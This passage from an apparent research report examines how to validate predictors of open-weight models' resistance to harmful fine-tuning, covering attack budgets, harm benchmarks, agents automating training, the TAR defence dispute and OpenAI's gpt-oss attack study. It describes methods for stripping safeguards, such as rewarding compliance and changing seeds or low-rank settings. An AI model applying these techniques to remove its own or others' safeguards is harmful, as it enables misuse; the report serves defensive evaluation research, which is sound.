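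Smaller models score lower, but mainly because they are less able. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion version, though the two refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A predictor that ranked these two models correctly might be measuring only their size.

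Results vary more when the attack is weak. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned against this attack, held Qwen3-8B to 0.07, while the undefended model reached 0.56. Under the full-strength attack, every version in that experiment reached at least 0.82. A predictor could therefore give some information about how a model would respond to weak attacks, but a developer who publishes the weights can't limit attackers to those.

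### When measures of harm disagree

Hossain and colleagues also scored 48 combinations of model and attack with several harm benchmarks, each with its own requests and grading rules. The increase in StrongREJECT score after an attack had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the increase on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with the increase on the Safety Gap Toolkit's requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and 0.54 with the increase on Policy-Eval, which grades answers against companies' usage policies.

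Correlations this low leave a lot of room for a validation to go wrong. If a predictor has a rank correlation of r with one measure, and that measure has a rank correlation of ρ with another, then the predictor's correlation with the other measure can lie anywhere within

rρ ± √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²)).

With r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.54, the range is −0.07 to 0.94, so a predictor that looks good when checked against StrongREJECT could be excellent or worthless against Policy-Eval.

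Disagreement between measures can also make a good predictor look weaker than it is. Suppose two measures are equally noisy readings of the same underlying harm, with independent errors. A perfect predictor of that harm would then correlate with either measure at about the square root of ρ, the correlation between the two measures. That is 0.73 for the weakest of the three correlations and 0.84 for the strongest. The measures probably agree even less among the most successful attacks, whose results lie close together.

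Some of the noise comes from judges that mistake a poor answer for a harmful one. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human verdicts. In one of the two test sets, people had accepted 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks, and none of the 330 were refusals. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with people on 85.5% of these answers, but people had rejected more than a third of the answers it labeled harmful. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each, had the highest agreement at 95.2%, followed by StrongREJECT at 93.0%. These answers came from attacks through prompts, so error rates may differ for fine-tuned models.

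Researchers can make a validation study more reliable by naming their main measure of attack success in advance, reporting the predictor's accuracy against at least one other measure, and having people grade a sample of the answers. Choosing the measure that correlates best with the predictor after seeing the results would inflate the correlation, just as choosing the best of five formulas may have done for FRAG.

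### Dangerous knowledge and capability gain

Compliance is weak evidence that the answers would work, so Dombrowski and colleagues also measure the model's knowledge. They multiply the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy figure, they count whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have declined to answer. The safety gap is the product with safeguards removed minus the product with safeguards intact.

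In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards left accuracy roughly unchanged. Compliance was usually below 5% before the attack and reached as much as 95% after it. Using these round figures, accuracy multiplied by compliance rises from about 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85% accuracy, and from about 0.03 to 0.52 for one with 55% accuracy. The models look equally safe when released, and the difference between them appears only after the attack.

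But the product overstates the danger of weak models. A model that guesses every answer from four options still gets about 25%, so with full compliance it would score 0.25. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, 55% becomes 0.40 and 85% becomes 0.80, which makes the larger model's accuracy twice the small model's instead of about one and a half times. Even the rescaled figure may overstate the small model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions gets 46%, according to *Deep Ignorance*.

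In these experiments the attack left knowledge unchanged, so a developer could learn the post-attack accuracy by testing the released model, without a predictor. This is true even though knowledge varies much more between models than compliance does after an attack, which seems to make it a more useful thing to predict. The attack used 51 examples meant to teach compliance and none meant to teach biology, so the results don't show how much capability gain varies.

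*Deep Ignorance* has better evidence. It compares models of the same size and design that had similarly low scores for dangerous biology before any attack. Some were trained on data filtered to remove hazardous texts, while others were trained on all the data and then received circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. The filtered models also resisted better when the attack used 305 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) on hazardous topics.

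So models that look alike before an attack can gain very different amounts from it, and a useful predictor would tell them apart. The researchers built these models to differ, so they don't indicate how widely gains vary among ordinary releases. The contrast also depends on what the attacker may use, since every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them passages containing the answers. A study therefore has to state whether the attacked model may consult documents.

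The test should also have the predictor estimate the gain, which is the score after the attack minus the score before it. Suppose three invented models start at 30, 50 and 70 and gain 10, 2 and 5 points, finishing at 40, 52 and 75. Their starting scores have a rank correlation of 1 with their final scores, but don't show which model the attack improves most. A predictor has to beat the starting score as a baseline, measured so that refusals don't lower it.

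### Thresholds and training steps

If a study records the attack result as a score, researchers can convert it later to the yes or no that a release decision usually needs. A yes-or-no label loses most of that information, and researchers can't recover the score from it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a yes-or-no result when it reports that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. A model just below the line and one far below it would get the same label. If every model falls on the same side, as all 21 in TamperBench would with a line at 0.7 for harmfulness, the study can't distinguish a good predictor from one that gives every model the same answer.

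Counting the steps until safeguards fail gives a finer result, and inventors of defences often report their success this way. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, 2025) presented TAR as able to withstand hundreds of steps, and *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance for up to 10,000. The two counts are hard to compare because a step has no fixed size. One step in *Deep Ignorance* covers about 33,000 tokens, and other attacks use far fewer. The number of tokens or the amount of computation is a better unit, but even then the count can depend on details of the attack's setup. According to Zloczower and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) overturned earlier conclusions about TAR and another defence by changing details such as the random seed or the training data.

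If a model never fails within the budget, the number of steps to failure is unknown. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models with three step sizes, in 72 runs, and measured each run at 21 points over 3,375 steps. In every run the model ended more harmful than it began, but the rise ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Zephyr-7B with a defence called VAA never exceeded 0.069. Recording its failure time as 3,375 steps would be wrong, because we know only that any failure would come later. Analysts of medical trials face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods for incomplete times would work here.

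A long failure time may matter little to an attacker who keeps training. BECON's early lead, for example, vanished after 100 passes. On Llama-3.1-8B with the largest step size, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) argue that researchers should record the whole course of an attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. They test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and multiply its safety score (the error rate on WMDP's biology questions) by its capability score (average accuracy on three general tests). The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of this product. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the length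 of the attack.

Suppose capability stays at 0.6 while safety falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The product of the two, averaged over training, is 0.26 if safety falls at step 50 and 0.38 if it falls at step 400. At the end of training, the product is 0.24 in both cases.

Eleven models scored between 0.145 and 0.358, but small differences between their scores mean little. Each test had only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points for a score near 50%. Halving the number of examples per step changed one model's result by 0.022, more than the gap between second and fifth place.

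A more serious problem with using the integral as ground truth is that a low value can mean either that the model became dangerous or that it stopped working. The model protected by TAR had the lowest integral, 0.145, even though its safety averaged 0.917, because its capability had collapsed to 0.144. That low score is fair for judging a defence, which should leave the model useful, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how dangerous the model could become.

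Recording harmfulness throughout training is still useful because it can rise and then fall as training damages the model. In one run on Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, when general ability had fallen to roughly the level of guessing. An attacker would stop early and keep the more harmful version. Researchers can account for this by saving the model at many points in every run and taking the most harmful version within the limit on lost ability as the attack result. The record also shows how much training that version took.

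### From test scores to real harm

None of these outcomes measures harm directly. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, a direct measurement would need realistic high-risk requests, such as help with a cyber attack in progress, and correct answers written by experts. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous. Their product is a substitute, and they warn that it may overestimate the danger if a model handles the harmless test questions better than the dangerous requests.

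WMDP's biology questions test factual knowledge, while a real project may also require a model to use tools, interpret images and work through many steps. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's score by ten points without making it more useful to an attacker. It could also make the model much better at practical troubleshooting while leaving the score unchanged. Even if a validation study finds a high correlation between a predictor and the test score, it does not show how well the score predicts harm.

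The test format can itself create a correlation between a predictor and the attack result. If both use multiple-choice questions in the same style, a model that is good at spotting the likely option will score high on both. *Deep Ignorance* offers two ways to reduce this. One drops the biology questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model gives each answer on its own. Attacks on the models' internal signals were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but failed on the version without options, and the researchers suspect that the attacked models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A predictor that uses one format should therefore be compared with attack results measured in another. Developers can also write realistic tasks for private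 use and have specialists grade the answers, since these tasks don't have to be safe to publish.

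## What budget the test attacker should have

The test attacker's budget sets how much data, compute and expertise it may use. A study needs to fix all three, because a budget stated only as "1,000 training steps" doesn't specify what the attacker trains on or who picks the settings.

### Data

The amount of fine-tuning data is easy to count but hard to interpret unless the study also states the attacker's goal. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 documents on hazardous biology topics in its largest attack, and the models trained on filtered data still resisted the attack better than the others.

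How close the data is to the dangerous task matters more for some models than for others. A test attacker limited to encyclopedia articles would have exposed the weakness of the models protected by circuit breaking but revealed almost nothing about the limits of the filtered models, which learned nothing dangerous from such text.

Good data on a dangerous subject is also expensive. The documents in that attack come from the makers of the WMDP test, who spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting high-quality data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Dangerous data may be harder to get than WMDP's data, which is a fairly harmless substitute. Little is known about how much an attack improves with the effort put into its data. The same project produced both the documents and the questions, so the test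 attacker's data probably suited the test better than a real attacker's data would suit a real project.

### Compute

Researchers report compute in training steps, tokens or GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour). The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 GPU-hours, close to the 28.9 hours of the Evo 2 attack. Training one of the models from scratch took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as much compute.

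The paper also lists the budgets of ten earlier studies that tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest attack in each study ranges from 8 steps (Hu and colleagues, 2024) to 3,000 steps (Łucki and colleagues, 2024). Che and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning in no more than 16 steps. The table shows five of the ten studies, and its last column gives the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples in each step.

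| Study | Most steps | Most examples per step | Steps × examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The products for the earlier studies are upper limits on the number of examples processed, because a study's longest run may not have used the most examples per step. The differences are still large. Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but may have processed only a twentieth as many examples.

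A model that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning could still fail against a determined attacker. As *Deep Ignorance* points out, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, puts the rent of an H100, a slightly older chip, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the whole attack costs about $100. A sweep of 40 such runs would cost about $4,000, only 2% of what the WMDP material cost to make.

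The budget should also specify the number of runs, because 40 one-hour runs with different settings can give a different result from a single 40-hour run. *Deep Ignorance* ran four attacks on each model and plotted their average, but a real attacker would keep the best of the four.

### The result as a curve

Let W(b) be the strongest result that any attack could reach within budget b. W never falls as b grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can leave some of it unused, so researchers should plot the best result found at or below each budget. A predictor gives each model a single score, which cannot match a whole curve. Researchers can therefore validate it only at a stated budget b₀, by checking whether its scores agree with the attack results at b₀.

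Take two invented models, G and H, which both score 30 out of 100 on a test of dangerous skills before any attack. As before, the developer considers 60 too dangerous to release. G has already learned some of the relevant material but doesn't show it, so fine-tuning brings it out quickly and then has little left to add. H knows less but can learn much more from good data. With data and expertise fixed, and b in GPU-hours, suppose that their attack results follow

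G: 30 + 25 × (1 − e^(−b/10))

H: 30 + 50 × (1 − e^(−b/200))

| Budget | Result for G | Result for H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GPU-hours | 46 | 32 |
| 100 GPU-hours | 55 | 50 |
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 55 | 80 |

The curves cross at about 139 GPU-hours, and H passes 60 at about 183.

Suppose a predictor gives G a score of 45 and H a score of 33. If researchers attack both models for 10 GPU-hours, they will find that the order is correct and each score is within about a point of the result. If they attack for 1,000 GPU-hours, they will find that the order is wrong and the score for H is 47 points too low, so the predictor has missed a dangerous model. Another predictor, which gives G 55 and H 78, would get the order wrong in the 10-hour study and overestimate H by 46 points. The researchers would discard it, although it is the one that a developer about to publish the weights needs.

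Real attacks produce such reversals too. The BECON defence resisted the attack better than RepNoise after 10 passes through the attack data, but worse after 20.

OpenAI has begun to publish curves for other kinds of test. Its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives results across levels of reasoning effort because, according to OpenAI, a curve gives a fuller picture than a single score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to prompt attacks as a function of the attacker's budget. If the attacker has n attempts, the defence succeeds only if the model avoids giving unsafe help every time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the defence would hold 99% of the time against one attempt but only 37% of the time against 100.

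### What $36 can buy

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from a small fixed budget. The attacker had 8 GPU-hours, worth less than $36, and no outside data, experts or stronger models. The attacker started with an open-weight coding model of 32 billion parameters, run as an agent with software that let it issue commands and see the results. The agent solved 58% of 36 hacking puzzles from a contest for high-school students on a single attempt.

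The researchers compared five ways to spend the compute:

- make more attempts at each puzzle;
- allow more commands in each attempt;
- have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at other puzzles;
- have the model redesign the agent's way of working.

When each method's gain is plotted against the compute it uses, the attacker's best choice at any budget is the method with the highest curve at that point. At 8 GPU-hours, the best gain was over 40% of the starting rate, enough to raise a rate of 58% above 81%.

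That gain came from rewriting the instructions, which doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also raised the success rate on new puzzles, but it required practice puzzles and trial runs as well, which take up much of a small budget. A test limited to fine-tuning could therefore understate what an attacker can achieve with a budget this small. Testers should state in the budget whether the attacker may also spend compute on using the model after training it.

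Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can try again, and a login page that locks after a few failures prevents that. The gains were smaller when only the first attempt counted. The puzzles were also easy by professional standards, and the agent could check its answers at once, so the 40% may not carry over to harder work.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues model the success rate after k attempts as about exp(−a × k^(−c)), with a and c positive. If the rate is 58% after one attempt and c is set to 0.5 for illustration, it reaches 76% after 4 attempts and 87% after 16, so each further attempt adds less. They recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and commands until the success rate stops improving, and show that it has stopped. This advice needs some care when applied to fine-tuning, because Model H gains only two points in its first 10 GPU-hours, and a tester could easily mistake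 that slow start for the point where gains stop.

### Why expertise is the hardest to fix

Expertise has no natural unit. A study can count the hours that specialists worked, but someone who has fine-tuned a hundred models gets more done in an hour than a beginner does. An engineer who knows which step size works will also have trouble imitating an attacker who doesn't.

Expertise also affects how much an attacker gets from the other two axes. Rank and colleagues describe an AI agent that had ten hours on one chip to improve a small model's programming. It began training on about 203,000 examples, but the run timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to about 20,000 examples and finished. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time first, leaving more than twice as much compute for useful training.

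According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. A test attacker whose budget includes little expertise would then resemble most people who download a model but few of those a developer worries about. AI agents weaken that distinction because they can supply some of the skill a motivated person lacks.

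### Agents that do the training

In the test by Rank and colleagues, an agent receives one H100 chip, ten hours and a small language model that has not been trained as an assistant. The agent must raise the model's score on one of seven tests, which include mathematics, programming and science. It gets no starter code, preset strategy or human help, according to a summary of the rules by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the results. Four models and seven tests make 28 tasks, each costing up to about $30 in chip rental. The agent in the record above raised its model's score on the programming test from 0% to 37%, and using the agent cost $4.62 in fees.

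The untrained models average 7.5% on these tests, and the versions their developers trained as assistants average 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%. By March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 23.2%, and a later version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at ICML, gives 27.9% for the best agent. In November, Gao, Yu and colleagues measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

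Gao and colleagues gave their agents written advice on training and downloaded datasets, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% in their setup and 27.2% on the official leaderboard, which suggests the setup accounts for little of the rise.

Some of the improvement came only from the agents teaching the models to answer in the expected form, since the models scored 18.1% without any fine-tuning when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt. Progress was slowest on the hardest material. On competition mathematics, the models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5%, against 29% for the official versions. Dangerous skills probably resemble competition mathematics more than they resemble the easier tests, and good training data for them is scarcer.

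An attacker doesn't need a model that is good at everything, and on a narrow task an agent can beat a professional team whose model has to serve many purposes. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own assistant version of the model scored 67%.

None of these tasks involved a dangerous skill. An agent that a company runs on its own servers might refuse a task that did, or the company might notice. Those obstacles disappear if the agent is an open-weight model whose refusals the attacker has removed. Open-weight models can also be taught to do this work better. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,240 examples of other agents' training work, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. The number of tasks in which it completed at least one valid training run rose from 15 of 28 to all 28, and after the fine-tuning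 it improved the small model in 26.

Written advice can also replace some expertise. Gao and colleagues examined 100 attempts by agents with standard guidance and 100 by agents with extra guidance about common mistakes. With the extra guidance, attempts that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3. Attempts that produced a model unable to stop writing, because the agent had mishandled the end-of-text marker, fell from 23 to 14.

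As a result, the same budget allows a stronger attack than it once did. Suppose a study in September 2025 defined its weakest attacker as an unskilled person with one H100 for ten hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the work, that person could raise a small model's average score by 2.4 points. By November 2026, an attacker fitting the same description could raise it by nearly 29 points. A predictor validated against the 2025 attacks would have matched results that no longer reflect what an unskilled attacker can do, and some of the models it correctly called safe could now be dangerous models that it misses.

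A budget should therefore state the date and which agent the attacker may use, and researchers should repeat the attacks when much better agents appear. Agents make it easier to hold expertise constant within a study, because researchers can give the same agent the same instructions and hours for every model they attack. An agent with downloaded weights will also be unchanged a year later. Researchers need several runs per model, though, because results can vary widely. On the function-calling test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 50.8 points across runs, about what one success and two failures would give.

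### Several budgets, fixed in advance

Because models can change order as the budget grows, a validation study should test at several budgets. A study might use these three:

| Budget | Data | Compute | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | public datasets | 10 GPU-hours | a named AI agent, no human help |
| Middle | public datasets and $50,000 of expert-written examples | 1,000 GPU-hours, including a sweep | two engineers for two weeks |
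| High | a large set made by specialists | a seven-figure sum, as in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | a specialist team for several months |

Writing down the budget before anyone sees a result matters more than the exact figures. In the example of G and H, each predictor looks excellent at one budget and poor at another. If researchers could choose the budget afterwards, supporters of either predictor could publish a success. They could also keep extending an attack until its result happened to match the predictor's score, then stop.

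Most of the cost of testing at several budgets comes from the largest one. Attacking 30 models at 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours each takes 33,300 GPU-hours, or about $100,000 at $3 an hour. The 1,000-hour attacks account for 90% of that, so leaving out the two smaller budgets would save little. Researchers can also get some of the smaller-budget results from copies of the model saved during the 1,000-hour attack, though these results may be too low because the best settings for 1,000 hours are seldom the best for 10. The training data is a one-time expense because the same set works for every model.

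The objection is much stronger against a seven-figure budget. Thirty attacks at a million dollars each would cost $30 million, which few research groups could pay. A study could instead attack all 30 models at the lower budgets and only a handful, chosen before any attacks begin, at the highest. Most of the handful should be models with low predicted danger, since only those can turn out to be dangers the predictor missed. Five such attacks could uncover a missed danger but would be too few to reliably estimate how often the predictor misses one.

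## When an attack counts as best effort

A best-effort attack is the strongest attack found within a budget after a documented search over methods and settings. The budget limits the data, chips and time a test attacker may use, but two teams with the same budget can get very different results from the same model. The better result is still only a lower bound on the worst case. Researchers cannot prove that their attack was the strongest possible, but they can show that they searched hard, so the definition requires a documented search.

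Testers certify safes in much the same way. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating, which a safe earns by withstanding an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows the safe has withstood that attack, but not whether it would stop a thief with an hour and rarer tools.

### What a reader can check

Anyone who reads the record of an attack can check whether:

- the team tried several kinds of attack;
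- it ran a sweep for each promising kind;
- it repeated the best settings with different random seeds;
- it stopped under a rule fixed in advance, once further work added little;
- the attackers were independent of the people who designed the defence.

Variety in attack methods matters because a model that resists one method may fail against another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two attacks that involve no fine-tuning on models protected against harmful fine-tuning, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. No list of methods is complete, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which attack settings a thorough test needs and which are redundant.

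A team running a sweep, like the 40 runs for each model and attack in TamperBench, has to decide when to stop. If it picks settings at random, so that every run is equally likely to be the best, the chance that at least one of the next m runs beats all of the first n is m/(n + m). After 40 runs, another 40 have an even chance of producing a new best result. Since further runs can keep improving the best result, a stopping rule has to be based on the size of the improvement. For example, the team could stop once two successive rounds of 20 runs together raise the best result by less than two points, provided each round includes a method it hasn't tried before.

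The rule should apply to the whole search, because a single run can level off for reasons an attacker can get around. In one 1,000-step attack that Tamirisa and colleagues ran on their own defence, the training loss stopped falling after about 200 steps. Other researchers got past the same defence by changing the settings, so a tester who took that plateau as the limit would have underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve.

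People who designed a defence have an interest in seeing attacks fail, and they tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it. In a validation study, the same concern applies to the predictor. The attackers shouldn't see its scores until they have finished, or they may work harder on the models predicted to be dangerous.

### Luck between runs

Fine-tuning is partly random. For example, a number called the random seed determines the shuffled order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently.

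Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety results vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless questions and answers, repeated every run with five random seeds, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data (epochs). This gave 150 fine-tuned copies, including some trained on answers that one of the models had written itself. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four epochs, a one-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

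When the training answers came from people, the scores rose well above the original model's and then kept rising or stayed high as training continued. Part of the variation came from the measurement, because models usually generate text with some randomness and the same copy could score differently when the researchers tested it again. These repeated scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

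The experiment used small models and harmless data, so it doesn't show how much the seed matters in a deliberate attack. But it suggests that studies that keep the best run should use the same number of seeds on each model. If five runs spread over nine points, their standard deviation is probably about four points. Assuming a normal distribution, the best of five runs would then be about 4.5 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 7 points above it. If a team ran 20 seeds on one model and five on another, the first would look nearly three points more dangerous even if the two were equally dangerous.

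Picking the run with the best score also favors runs that scored high by luck. If 40 runs produced equally dangerous models, and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would be about four points too high. The team can correct for this by testing the winning model again on new questions and reporting the second score.

### The dispute over TAR

Seeds made a much larger difference in a dispute over TAR, a defence by Tamirisa and colleagues. They first train the model so that its internal signals on a hazardous topic turn into noise. Then they repeatedly simulate a 64-step attack and adjust the model's starting weights so that its predictions on the topic stay close to random after the attack. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attackers, most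 of them variants of one method.

Qi and colleagues used the published model and the inventors' code to run three of the inventors' 1,000-step attacks five times each, with different seeds. The model started at about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. In the original tests, two of the attacks had not raised this score, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the undefended model's score of about 70%.

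The originally reported figures were plausible, since they fell within the range of the repeats, but the inventors had reported too few runs to reveal the danger. If an attack breaks a defence in one run out of five, a single run will miss this 80% of the time, five runs 33% of the time, and 20 runs about 1% of the time.

RepNoise had the same weakness. Its original code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, and at two of the three step sizes, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model.

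Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR sometimes resisted attacks. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and the resulting jumps in the weights probably damaged the model too badly for it to relearn anything. An attack that began more gently avoided the jumps and succeeded consistently. Fine-tuning on the biology texts that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the lost accuracy. Those texts should have contained none of the removed knowledge, so the model had probably never lost it.

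The original paper reported the average result over all 28 attackers, which made the defence look stronger. Only two of them used low-rank fine-tuning, the method that broke TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two bring it to 65%. The average is 31%, which looks safe, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results varied between seeds at 1,000 steps and traced the problem to their software, where a standard component had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, they had tested TAR only on orders of examples that had already occurred during its training.

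They also found that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities contained a lot of the hazardous material that the training was supposed to remove. This left the first published version open to attack without any fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues raised its accuracy from 25% to above 45% just by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its whole answers. A second version, trained on cleaned data, fixed this weakness, and they used that version for the repeated attacks.

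The current paper tests 26 attackers, averaging three seeds for each, and claims consistent resistance for 500 steps against nearly all of them. The average biology score after an attack is 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The paper acknowledges that protection against low-rank fine-tuning varies. The corrected claim is much more modest than the original, but it still rests on an average over attacks that the inventors chose.

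### Why outsiders get further

Casper and colleagues found a gap across the field between inventors' claims and the results of outside tests, and TAR is an example. Ordinary unlearning and safety training usually fail within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

Part of the gap arises because inventors often count training examples while outsiders count steps. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, so the two groups could be describing the same resistance. TAR is easier to compare because both claims are in steps, and the reported resistance fell from 5,000 steps to about 500.

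Inventors also improve a defence against the attacks they know, and those attacks are then no longer a fair test. One attack on an early version of TAR trained the model on harmless text before the hazardous text, and the model then averaged 58.7% on the biology questions. When Tamirisa and colleagues included a short version of this attack in TAR's training, the average fell to 29.7%. This is evidence, as they say, that specific weaknesses can be patched, but the attack now gives little information about how well TAR would resist an attack it was not trained against.

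Some of TAR's resistance may also have come from damage to the model. Qi and colleagues found that the second version of TAR cut the model's score on a school mathematics test from 74% to 5%, and that the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

Outsiders can be biased too, because breaking a well-known defence makes a better paper than failing to break it. This bias is less of a problem, since others can reproduce a successful attack from the published settings. When an outside attack fails, readers still need a record of what the team tried.

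### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of gpt-oss by a team with far more resources than most outside testers. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong software for reinforcement fine-tuning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers attacked a nearly finished version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters.

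They first used reinforcement fine-tuning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. After they adjusted the settings, refusals fell to almost zero and the model kept its general ability.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned. The training material combined public and internal biology questions, examples of web research and the data for removing refusals. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team also used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

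o3 was the main yardstick because OpenAI had already judged it to be below its "High" danger level. On the company's four biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

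The cybersecurity attack used 264 puzzles from hacking contests and gave the model a command line and a browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept professional-level puzzles for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on that test, but by less than the margin of error, and it scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a series of steps, neither model solved any task without hints.

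The team tried several alternatives in cybersecurity:

- supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger internal model;
- the same training after gpt-oss had reworded those attempts itself;
- having the model propose several next commands and choose the best.

None of these gained more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't. In biology, having the model answer a question several times and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

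Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the browser rarely helped with them, so there was much less to gain from either change. Most failures on these tasks came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. gpt-oss had already received extensive reinforcement training, which may explain why further reinforcement training added little.

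A small gain from an attack can mean that the model had little left to learn or that the attack taught it poorly. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger in cybersecurity, where several methods failed, than in biology, where nearly all the effort went into one kind of training. The paper also reports no repeats of the attacks with different seeds. Its margins of error come from resampling test questions or attempts, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

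The researchers admit several limits. Their specialist datasets were fairly small and left out important skills; for example, they had no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were simple, and earlier work had obtained better results by dividing a task among several agents. These limits would tend to make the attack weaker than the worst case. The researchers also admit that most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and that some had margins of error several points wide.

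### The experiment OpenAI left out

Reinforcement fine-tuning mostly improves how a model uses what it knows. An attacker who wants to add knowledge could instead continue pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary text. This might work especially well on gpt-oss, because OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from its pre-training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets.

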